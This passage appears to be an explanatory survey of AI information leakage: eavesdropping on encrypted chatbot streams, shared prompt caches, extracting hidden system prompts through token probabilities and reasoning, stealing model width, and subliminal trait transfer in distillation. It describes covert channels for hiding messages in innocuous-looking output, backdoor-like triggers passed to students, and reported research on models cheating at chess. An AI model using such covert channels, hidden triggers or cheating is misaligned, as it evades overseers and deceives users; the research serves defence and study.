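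The attacks also slow down as the vocabulary grows. Kamara and colleagues tested at most 1,500 words and estimated that half a million would take more than 2^57 steps. They concluded that attacks of this kind are not yet practical. Many attacks also assume continuous observation, but *Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (2025) points out that real observers often get only intermittent glimpses.

### Why encrypted chat leaks lengths

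Web encryption hides the content of a message but not its size:

size of encrypted message = size of original + a constant

If the hospital's system replies only "yes" or "no", the encrypted "yes" is one character longer, so the visitor can tell the answer from its length. The visitor couldn't tell "positive" from "negative" this way, because both have eight letters.

A chatbot leaks more because it streams its reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. An onlooker sees a series of encrypted messages whose sizes reveal the length of each token. Many sentences fit a given series of lengths, but some are much more likely than others.

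Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to reconstruct text from a series of token lengths. They gave it neighbouring sentences as context and trained it on the target chatbot's own writing, since chatbots tend to reuse phrases. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. They demonstrated the attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot.

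Timing can also reveal something about the text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work on services that speed up generation with methods that produce easy text faster, so the gaps between messages depend on what the model is writing. The total time also gives a rough token count, which can reveal, for example, the language a model is translating into.

### Whisper Leak

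McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations on one sensitive topic without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to 28 language models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. Then they trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested them on phrasings left out of the training data.

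Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The study's main score averages precision over all levels of recall. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The scores ranged from 71.2% for an Amazon model to 100% (rounded to one decimal place) for a Mistral model. Sizes were usually far more revealing than timing.

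The topic would be much rarer in ordinary traffic than in this mixture, so McDonald and Bar Or projected results for 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that an onlooker could find a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision for 17 models, and half for eight of those models.

The 100% precision is less certain than it looks. Even if a classifier flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while a classifier with 20% recall would catch the one relevant conversation one time in five, so its precision would be about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that the projection goes well beyond their test data.

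The study tested just one topic against unrelated questions from every subject, so it doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from tax evasion. But accuracy kept improving as the researchers added training data. An onlooker who watches the same person for months can also flag several conversations, which are much stronger evidence than one.

### Prompt caches

Timing can reveal one customer's questions to another. A language model does a good deal of calculation on a prompt before it writes the first token of its reply. Many services cache the results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast reply can infer that somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

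Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each one they compared two sets of 250 response times:

1. To produce fast replies, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and then another account sent a prompt that began with the same letters.
2. To produce slow replies, an account sent random letters that nobody had sent before.

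Without a shared cache, the two sets should look alike. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, separate customers shared a cache for at least one model.

A single response time was weaker evidence than the whole set. Individual timings on the shared caches scored between 70% and 100% on the same kind of measure as in *Whisper Leak*, where guessing would score about 50%. The prompts were also very long, which makes the time saved by caching easier to detect. The audit therefore shows that the caches were shared, but not that a stranger could easily have discovered what somebody typed in a short message.

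Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, and asks whether gateways undo this. A gateway such as OpenRouter passes on requests from many customers, and if it uses the same credentials for all of them, a provider may treat them as one organisation and let them share a cache.

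### The state of fixes in 2026

After Weiss and colleagues' study, the internet company Cloudflare began adding random padding to each streamed token. McDonald and Bar Or alerted providers in June 2025, and by November OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Other providers declined or never replied. All the results in *Whisper Leak* predate the fixes.

*SkillWatermark* (August 2026) says that padding and batching have made Weiss and colleagues' attack ineffective. It also argues that classifiers like those in *Whisper Leak* are limited because they depend on having seen similar prompts in training, and people can type anything.

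Encrypted traffic still reveals information. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026) cites a benchmark in which classifiers identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, and another study in which researchers could often tell which AI agent had produced the traffic. Knowing which model a person uses is much less revealing than knowing what they asked. But if an agent searches the web for its user, an onlooker may see the names of the sites it visits and guess the question from those.

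*SkillWatermark* presents an active method that turns a side channel into a covert channel. It uses innocuous-looking prompts to make an agent's traffic follow patterns that encode private information.

### What each defence hides and what it costs

| Defence | What it hides | What an onlooker can still see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact size of each message | Timing, the number of messages and, over many messages, the average size | Some extra data |
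| Padding to one size | The size of every message | Timing and the number of messages | More data, especially if sizes vary widely |
| Batching | The sizes of single tokens and the gaps between them | The approximate length and duration of the reply | Text arrives in bursts |
| Fixed response times or sending rates | Differences in speed | Message sizes, and the total duration if it varies | Delay, extra data or both |
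| Dummy queries or messages | How many are real | Any pattern that the dummies fail to imitate | Extra traffic |
| Frequency smoothing | Which questions are common | The order of questions | Extra index entries or dummy queries |
| Separate caches | Other customers' prompts | Sizes and timing on the network | Fewer fast replies |

Random padding and padding to a fixed length differ most when answers repeat. Suppose the hospital's system adds a random number of characters, from 0 to 9, to every "yes" or "no". A padded "yes" has 3 to 12 characters and a padded "no" has 2 to 11, so only a length of 12 or 2 reveals the answer, which happens one time in ten. If the doctor asks the same question 20 times and the answer stays the same, the visitor has an 88% chance of learning it. Adding one character to every "no" would hide the answer completely and use less data.

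McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in batches of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding dummy messages, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic, lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. The defences were unusually weak on this model. For most of the others tested, batches of five removed most of the risk. Batching was less reliable as providers had deployed it. Alibaba's models sent about four tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed, whereas two of Google's sent about 55 and were among the safest.

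Each of these defences leaves other clues untouched. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) therefore concludes that a defence has to reshape the whole pattern of traffic. Sending messages of one size at a fixed rate comes closest. This applies the principle behind Christiano's checker, which always reported at the end of ten minutes, to a whole stream of messages. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reports that BuFLO, a defence of this type designed to hide which websites people visit, adds over 100% to the data sent. NetShaper, a system with lower overhead, applies differential privacy to traffic, so an operator can choose how much leakage to accept.

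Delays can also protect a shared cache. *Mirage* (2026) holds back fast replies until they look like slow ones. It delays them to a time that 97% of uncached replies would beat, because some uncached replies take much longer than average and a delay to the average time wouldn't be enough. It delays later tokens as well as the first, since tokens that piled up behind the first would arrive in a burst that revealed the delay. To limit the slowdown, it delays replies only when the requests look like somebody probing the cache.

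For encrypted search, an operator can make every label equally common. To do this on the ward with dummy queries alone, the system would have to add 40 about test results, 45 about the pharmacy and 55 about the chaplain for every 100 real questions, or 140 in all. It could instead give the question about beds 12 labels, the test results 4, the pharmacy 3 and the chaplain 1, and pick one of a question's labels at random each time it is asked. Each of the 20 labels would then appear 5% of the time without any dummies, but the index would have 20 entries instead of 4.

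Equalising how often a server looks up each entry, as the PANCAKE system provably does, doesn't hide the order of queries. In *IHOP*, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021) used the tendency of some queries to follow others to identify about 48% of the keywords PANCAKE protected, even with poor information about the client's habits. They modelled those habits on links between Wikipedia pages, and the later results on real logs suggest that actual searches would be harder to identify.

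Islam and colleagues proposed hiding the results instead. The operator sorts the words into groups and adds irrelevant documents to their results until every word in a group returns the same documents. The client discards the irrelevant ones after decrypting them. With four words to a group, an observer who relies on the results alone can identify the right word at most one time in four. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't cover how often each word is searched for. If people searched for the four words in the same proportions as the ward's four questions, an observer who always guessed the most common word would be right 60% of the time.

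Stronger methods exist for both problems, but they make searches slower. Oblivious RAM, a technique that disguises which stored items a client is reading, hides everything about a search except the number of results, but it is slower than an ordinary encrypted index. Fully homomorphic encryption hides that number too, but the server has to process the entire collection for every search. Shang, Oya and colleagues (2021), in *Obfuscated Access and Search Patterns in Searchable Encryption*, aim for a compromise that partly hides the patterns.

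Full protection adds the least overhead when the answers are short. A system limited to "yes", "no" and "unknown" could pad every reply to seven characters and send it a fixed time after the question. A chatbot whose replies average 300 tokens but can run to 3,000 would have to send ten times as much data to make them all the same length. In either case, an observer could still see when somebody asked a question, unless the system also sent dummy questions at other times.

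## Language model services: what answers reveal about hidden instructions and the model

Padding and encryption keep a chatbot's replies from onlookers, but the customer still reads them in full and can learn things from them that the company behind the chatbot wanted to keep secret.

Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that runs on a language model rented from a provider. Before each conversation, the bank's software gives the model a page of hidden instructions, called a system prompt. One instruction is to recommend the gold account unless the customer seems to have a low income. A customer asks which account to open, and the chatbot replies "The gold account". That reply depends on the bank's instructions as well as the customer's question.

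Every service returns text, and some return two other things as well. One is token probabilities. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then picks a token, and the service may report the probabilities of the most likely ones, which developers use to judge how confident the model was. If "gold" had a probability of 99% for one customer and 60% for another who mentioned a part-time job, both would read the same reply, but the difference in probability would be evidence that income matters.

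The other is reasoning, the steps that many models write out before they answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains that this is ordinary text that a program diverts into a separate stream. In the bank's case, the reasoning might quote the line about the gold account.

The three channels differ greatly in how much information they can carry. A bare "yes" or "no" carries at most 1 bit. The probability of "yes", given to three decimal places, has 1,001 possible values and can carry about 10 bits. A thousand tokens of reasoning, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in principle carry more than 16,000 bits.

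### What lies behind a "yes"

In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured how much information the scores contain beyond what was asked for. They showed three models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the image from the scores for each answer. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on facts about the object in the question, for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B.

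| What the classifier saw | Colour (8 options) | Material (2 options) | Size (2 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| The scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 50% | 56% |
| Only the top 20 scores for each answer | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| Close to 200 scores | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| The model's internal state | 85% | 84% | 89% |

These figures include questions that named the colour, material or size. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested the unnamed attributes separately and could still recover them, though somewhat less accurately. The scores also contained information about the rest of the picture. In ordinary photographs, about 50% of which include a person, a classifier given several hundred scores could tell with 92% accuracy whether a person was present, even though the question was about something else. With only the top 20 scores, its accuracy fell to 58%.

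The person who uploaded a picture already knows what is in it, so they learn nothing from the scores. The scores leak information when someone else sees them without the picture, for instance in a log that a company believes contains only harmless answers. They could also leak information if the hidden material belongs to the operator, as the bank's instructions do.

### A minimum number of queries

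Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum for the number of questions it would take to recover the bank's instructions. They measure the bits that one query leaks about the target as the mutual information I(Z;T), where T is what the attacker wants to know and Z is everything the attacker observes from the query, whether text, token probabilities or reasoning.

Suppose the instructions are one of K equally likely texts, the attacker will accept a probability ε of naming the wrong one, and no query reveals more than I(Z;T) bits. The argument has four steps:

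1. To name the right text with an error of at most ε, the attacker must learn at least (1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1 bits. This is a standard result called Fano's inequality.
2. N queries reveal at most N × I(Z;T) bits.
3. The attacker therefore needs at least ((1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1) / I(Z;T) queries.
4. If K is large enough, the top line of that fraction is at least log2(1/ε), which gives the simpler bound

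N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

For an error ε of 1%, log2(1/ε) is 6.64 bits. If each query leaks 0.05 bits, the attacker needs at least 133 queries. If each leaks 0.5 bits, the minimum falls to 14. Reducing the error has a smaller effect. At 0.5 bits per query, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raises the minimum only from 14 to 20.

The simpler bound leaves out the number of possible texts, so it can be far too low. With about a million candidates (2^20) and 0.5 bits per query, the formula in the third step gives 38 queries, while the simpler one gives 14. A full page of instructions has far more than a million possible texts.

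The simpler bound also requires at least 211 candidates when the error is 1%. It fails for a yes-or-no secret, although Kaneko and Baldwin state it for all kinds of targets. If the attacker only wants to know whether the chatbot has hidden instructions, and the chatbot answers truthfully, one query leaks 1 bit and is enough, whereas the formula would require seven queries.

The paper also describes a strategy for yes-or-no targets that needs about as few queries as the formula suggests. The attacker keeps a running total of the evidence and stops once the odds favor one answer strongly enough, such as 99 to 1 for an error of 1%. Operators therefore can't count on attackers needing many more queries than the minimum.

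### What each extra channel was worth

Kaneko and Baldwin compared the formula with real attacks on seven models. For the test on hidden instructions, they used five of these: three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models, all with publicly available weights. The instructions came from a public collection of system prompts, and an attack counted as successful if the recovered text was at least 80% similar to the original on a standard measure of overlap. They allowed up to 2,000 queries per attack.

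Kaneko and Baldwin repeated the attacks while varying how much of the model's output the attacker could see. Attacks took about 1,000 queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the answer text. Adding token scores cut this to about 100, and showing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. These rough totals combine attacks on hidden instructions with two other kinds of attack. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that scores and reasoning together reduce the number of queries about tenfold.

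When attackers adapted each query to the replies so far, doubling the leakage halved the number of queries they needed, much as the formula predicts. Attackers who reworded their requests without using the replies needed far more queries and gained little or nothing from the extra information. The danger of a leak therefore depends on whether attackers know how to adapt their queries to the replies, and operators should assume that some do.

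Making the models' word choices less random reduced the leakage and raised the number of queries needed. Kaneko and Baldwin had to use settings outside the normal range to test the limits of this effect, and those settings make replies less varied for all users.

Two features of the measurements limit what an operator can do with them. In the estimates, T was a label recording whether the attack had succeeded, not the text of the instructions, so a figure of 0.5 bits per query doesn't mean that each reply gave away half a bit of the system prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin also used methods designed never to overestimate the leakage. If an estimate is too low, the calculated minimum number of queries is too high, and an operator who sets a query limit just below that minimum may be less safe than the formula suggests.

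A system with low average leakage can also occasionally reveal its whole secret, as Smith's program did. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) notes that a single direct question might extract the entire secret from an unprotected system. *Spore* (2026) reports leakage of more than 1 bit per query from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is possible because a reply contains many tokens.

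### Why token probabilities reveal a model's width

Token probabilities also reveal something about the model itself. A language model condenses the text it has read into a list of d numbers, its hidden state h. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of numbers, the output matrix W, to get a score for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

The matrix has v rows and d columns, and v is usually much larger than d. For example, a model might compute 100,000 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

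A tiny model might have a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of three tokens. "Yes" gets a score of a, "no" gets b, and "maybe" gets a + b, so the score for "maybe" is the sum of the other two for any input. Because the three scores are computed from only two numbers, they can vary in only two independent ways.

The rank of a collection of score lists is the number of independent ways the lists vary. It can't exceed d, and a large and varied collection normally reaches it. An outsider can therefore use the lists to work out d, the width of the model, which many companies keep secret. Reporting probabilities instead of scores does little to hide d, because the logarithm of a probability is the token's score minus a number that is the same for every token in the list.

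Two teams published this finding in March 2024. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) measured the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo as between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and any errors in the data would make the model look wider than it was.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older models, ada and babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. For less than $20, they also recovered the two models' output matrices, apart from an ambiguity that the scores can't resolve. OpenAI also confirmed the width they found for gpt-3.5-turbo but asked them not to publish it, so Finlayson and colleagues' guess for that model remains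 unconfirmed.

A model's width gives a competitor a rough idea of its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues thought customers could use the leak to check which model a company was running, because each model's scores follow their own pattern. If the scores changed but still fitted the old pattern, the company might have changed part of the model or its hidden instructions. Customers could detect such a change without learning what the instructions said.

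Training a model to refuse questions about its design does not stop this leak. The model's width can be worked out from the scores behind ordinary answers, because the arithmetic that produces those scores depends on it.

### What providers changed and what they show in 2026

Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the measurement harder or more expensive. The cheapest methods had relied on reading token probabilities while using a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Customers use this setting for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words, so removing it would have inconvenienced them. Finlayson and colleagues considered hiding the probabilities, removing the setting and redesigning the model, and concluded that every obvious fix had serious drawbacks.

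OpenAI has since closed the channel on its strongest models. According to its current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request token probabilities while a model is reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never provide these probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let customers turn reasoning off. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

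Fedzechkina and colleagues report that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still show the top 20 tokens, the number the researchers used for the third row of the table above. Companies that run a model themselves with vLLM, a popular free program, can show as many tokens as they like.

OpenAI also withholds most of its models' reasoning, which its *Reasoning models* describes as internal text that a model produces before its response. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, also from OpenAI, explains that the models OpenAI hosts don't provide the raw reasoning, while gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, does. According to documentation quoted in a forum post, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, customers of the hosted models can get a summary instead, and its level of detail depends on the model.

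A summary carries less information than the full reasoning and can leave out instructions that the reasoning quotes. But the hidden reasoning still affects the answer. If the bank's instructions lead the model to recommend the gold account, the customer will see that recommendation even if the summary omits the instructions.

### Semantic leakage

Text can also reveal things that nobody tried to extract. When OpenAI's GPT-4o received the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but a man's favourite colour is almost no evidence of his job. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage, meaning that an irrelevant detail in the prompt influences the answer more than it would in natural text. In another of their examples, the prompt described a man who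 likes koalas, and a model named eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

Researchers wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant detail, such as "yellow", and paired each with a version without it, such as "He works as a". They ran both versions on 13 models and checked which answer was closer in meaning to the detail. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the prompt with the detail was closer. If the detail had no influence, the score would be about 50%.

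Every model scored above 50%. GPT-4o scored 70%, 77% and 85% on the three automatic measures of similarity. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged answers from two of the models. Their judgments gave the larger Llama 3 model a score of 67%, slightly below its automatic scores of 71% to 77%. Human judges found that GPT-4o leaked at similar rates in Chinese and Hebrew.

Meta's Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that training. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific answers, such as "school bus driver", over bland ones, such as "teacher", and that an irrelevant detail in the prompt is an easy way to make an answer specific.

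The Llama models also leaked most when they always chose the most likely word, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin found that less randomness protected hidden instructions. These results may be compatible, because repeating a question to a model that always gives its most likely answer reveals little more, but that answer can still depend heavily on an irrelevant detail.

Gonen and colleagues chose prompts that seemed likely to leak, so the scores probably overstate how often leakage happens in ordinary use. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. The score measures how often an answer leans towards the detail, not how much a reader could infer from the answer.

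As an invented example, suppose half of all customers have told a chatbot that they like yellow, and an onlooker sees only the chatbot's guess at a customer's job. The chatbot guesses "school bus driver" for 30% of those who like yellow and 2% of the others. An onlooker who sees that guess can be 94% sure that the customer likes yellow. The onlooker learns much less from most other guesses, so the average leak is only 0.12 bits per answer.

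### How this differs from deliberate disclosure

If a customer asks a bank's chatbot for its instructions and it recites them, the customer knows what they have learned, and the bank can find the text in its records. Semantic leakage, in which a detail in the instructions influences an unrelated answer, is harder to notice because the answer looks like an ordinary reply. A customer who doesn't know about the detail may see only a slightly odd guess.

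A system could also reveal a detail deliberately but secretly, for example by using "plumber" to mean yellow and "teacher" to mean blue. Gonen and colleagues' test would probably miss this, because it detects associations that any reader might recognise, and plumbers have no particular association with yellow. The code would work as long as an accomplice knew it. It would be a covert channel, whereas semantic leakage is a side channel, and a system could start using it after testing had ended.

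The remedies also differ. The bank could reduce semantic leakage by keeping irrelevant details out of the prompt, so that they can't influence the model's answers. That wouldn't stop a system from sending coded messages about anything it did know, or protect the instructions, which the chatbot needs to do its job.

### Trying to keep one fact secret

A chatbot may need a fact that it mustn't reveal. In *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering*, Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha (2023) tried to build a question-answering system that could keep such facts secret. They left the secrets in its documents, because harmless answers may depend on the same passages, and added a second question-answerer that could read only the secrets. Both programs received each question, and the system withheld the reply if their answers were similar enough.

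Across more than 190,000 questions, the system wrongly refused 3% to 4% of the time. It leaked secrets in 23% to 26% of cases, compared with 43% without the filter. These leak rates appear to be shares of all answers, since an unprotected program cannot withhold any secret. When most of the questions were about secrets, nearly half of the secrets leaked. The averages include tests in which the second program had only part of the secret text. Results would have been better with the complete file, but some secrets leaked even then.

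The failures show how much the filter depended on the second program giving the same answer as the first. In one test, a passage about Kenya was secret, and the question asked which mountain has snow all year round. The main program answered "Mount Kenya". The second program found "Mount Wilson" in its secret file instead, so the answers didn't match and the filter let the secret through.

False refusals often involved numbers. In one case, the answer to a question about the number of weight rooms in an athletic centre was "three", while the second program found "two" in a secret passage about chemistry. The filter treated the numbers as similar and withheld the harmless answer.

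Rollings and colleagues wanted users not to notice that anything was missing, because an obvious omission arouses suspicion. Like the auditor that exposed Flynn's salary by refusing a question, the filter bases its decision on the true answer, so an asker who sees a refusal can also infer that the answer probably resembles something in the secret file. The filter checks each answer separately, so it can't stop an asker from combining several harmless ones, a problem that Rollings and colleagues left for later work.

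*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a secret without stating it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but must never say it. Its hints make the word easy to guess. Another knows the user's gender and needs that knowledge to give helpful answers. Its replies often look innocent, so a reader would struggle to discover the secret from the text alone. A filter that looks for a stated secret could pass all of those replies, even though the secret helped determine their content.

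## Training on a model's answers: traits and abilities that pass through them

A person reading such replies may never find the secret, but a second model trained on thousands of them can learn it. Developers call this kind of training distillation. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The student starts with its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and training adjusts them until its answers resemble the teacher's. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

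### How answers add up to an ability

Suppose a taxi firm's boxed system quotes fares but keeps its pricing rule secret. It quotes £9 for 5 km and £14 for 10 km. A rival who assumes the rule is a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre can work out that the charge is £4 and the rate is £1. The rival can then quote £41 for a 37 km journey that nobody has asked the firm about. Each answer contained only a fare, but, as with the PIN checker, it ruled out some possibilities, in this case possible pricing rules.

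A student model needs more answers to learn a more complicated rule. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a rule that no language model could have encountered before, a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The network has only 420 weights, but an Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed 50,000 worked examples to predict its outputs well. When the teacher is a language model, it has billions of weights, but the student has usually learned most of what it needs elsewhere, so the teacher's answers only have to supply the rest.

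### The owl experiment

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that answers can also pass on traits unrelated to the questions, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and another copy trained on those numbers developed the same preference. They found the same effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a harmful tendency.

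Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment using the original code. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They gave a model a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This made it the teacher.
2. They showed the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to add up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. It wrote 30,000 continuations.
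3. A program discarded any continuation that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and they kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these, without the hidden instruction. This was the student.
5. They trained a control student in the same way on numbers from a model that had never received the instruction.
6. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

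OpenAI no longer offers the training service that Cloud's team used, so the replication used models that anyone can download. It confirmed the effect for several animals in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was larger for politicians. When the hidden instruction favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control.

The results varied widely by animal, model and type of data. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers. Training also damaged some students. Qwen gave a proper answer to the question about animals 99% of the time before training and about 50% of the time afterward.

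Small changes to the test can hide the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on 10,000 sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves. Every training example began with a line identifying the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies when the test questions began with the same line, but in only 0.9% when they began with Qwen's usual line. A check for unwanted traits could therefore miss one if its questions began with a different line from the training examples.

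### Why a shared starting point matters

In Cloud's experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, shows why this could matter. The weight a is the model's fondness for owls, and the model writes the number 500 + a + 2b. Researchers create the teacher by raising a to 1, so the teacher writes 501.

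The student still writes 500. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so b rises twice as fast as a. When a reaches 0.2 and b reaches 0.4, the student also writes 501. Its fondness for owls, a, has risen from 0 to 0.2, although it trained only on a number. If the student had been a model that writes 500 − a + 2b, learning to write 501 would have lowered a to −0.2 and made it like owls less.

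Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain this. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

1. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher. It changes the model's outputs by approximately JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight.
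2. The student has the same starting weights without the change, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by JΔ.
3. A small training step that reduces the square of this difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ.
4. The overlap between that direction and Δ is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is a square and can't be negative.

The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the questions are about. A student that started with different weights would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative.

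The theorem guarantees only a little movement towards the teacher. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the first training step pointed only weakly towards the teacher's trait, but that students came much closer to it over many steps.

Later experiments suggest that having the teacher and student start from the same model helps a great deal but isn't essential. Tang and colleagues trained students from Pythia, a family of small open models. A student passed their test if it gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The strongest results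 across different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass favourable attitudes towards Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families, with some caveats.

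The hidden instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activity while the teacher was writing numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. The same direction represents something else in a different model, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

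Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Blank's team and Nief's team found that the trait passed only when they trained a small add-on and left the model's original weights unchanged, but Tang and colleagues found that it passed when they adjusted all the weights of a small Pythia model.

### Abilities and hidden triggers

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction could produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether unrelated answers could also pass on more complicated traits and abilities. In each experiment, teacher and student came from the same Qwen model, and filters removed material related to the task. The table gives accuracy for counting letters, the share of variation explained for the random network, and how often the behaviour occurred for the other two.

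| What the student acquired | What it trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a text | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting the random network | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 unrelated answers | 27% for a simple linear formula | 38% | 92% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | About 90,000 number sequences | 0% for men's names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
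| Cheating in a chess game it can't win honestly | 100,000 number sequences | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The controls suggest that the teacher's abilities and habits, rather than the extra training, caused the results. A student trained on an unmodified model's answers to the same unrelated instructions counted letters correctly 26.6% of the time, and the control students in the chess test cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

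The letter-counting result also goes beyond what Blank's explanation covers. The best single direction that Dubiński's team could find raised accuracy to only 48.8%.

The French rule is the most worrying of the four for people testing models, because the student behaves normally until a particular kind of name appears. But the setups were artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know how often such transfer happens in commercial distillation.

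### Any valid continuation will do

A request to continue a list with ten numbers between 0 and 999 has 10^30 correct answers. The request doesn't specify which one to give, so the teacher's choice can carry up to 99.7 bits of other information. The order of lemmas in a proof can carry information in the same way. This can happen without the teacher trying to send a message, if the hidden instruction makes some valid continuations slightly more likely than others.

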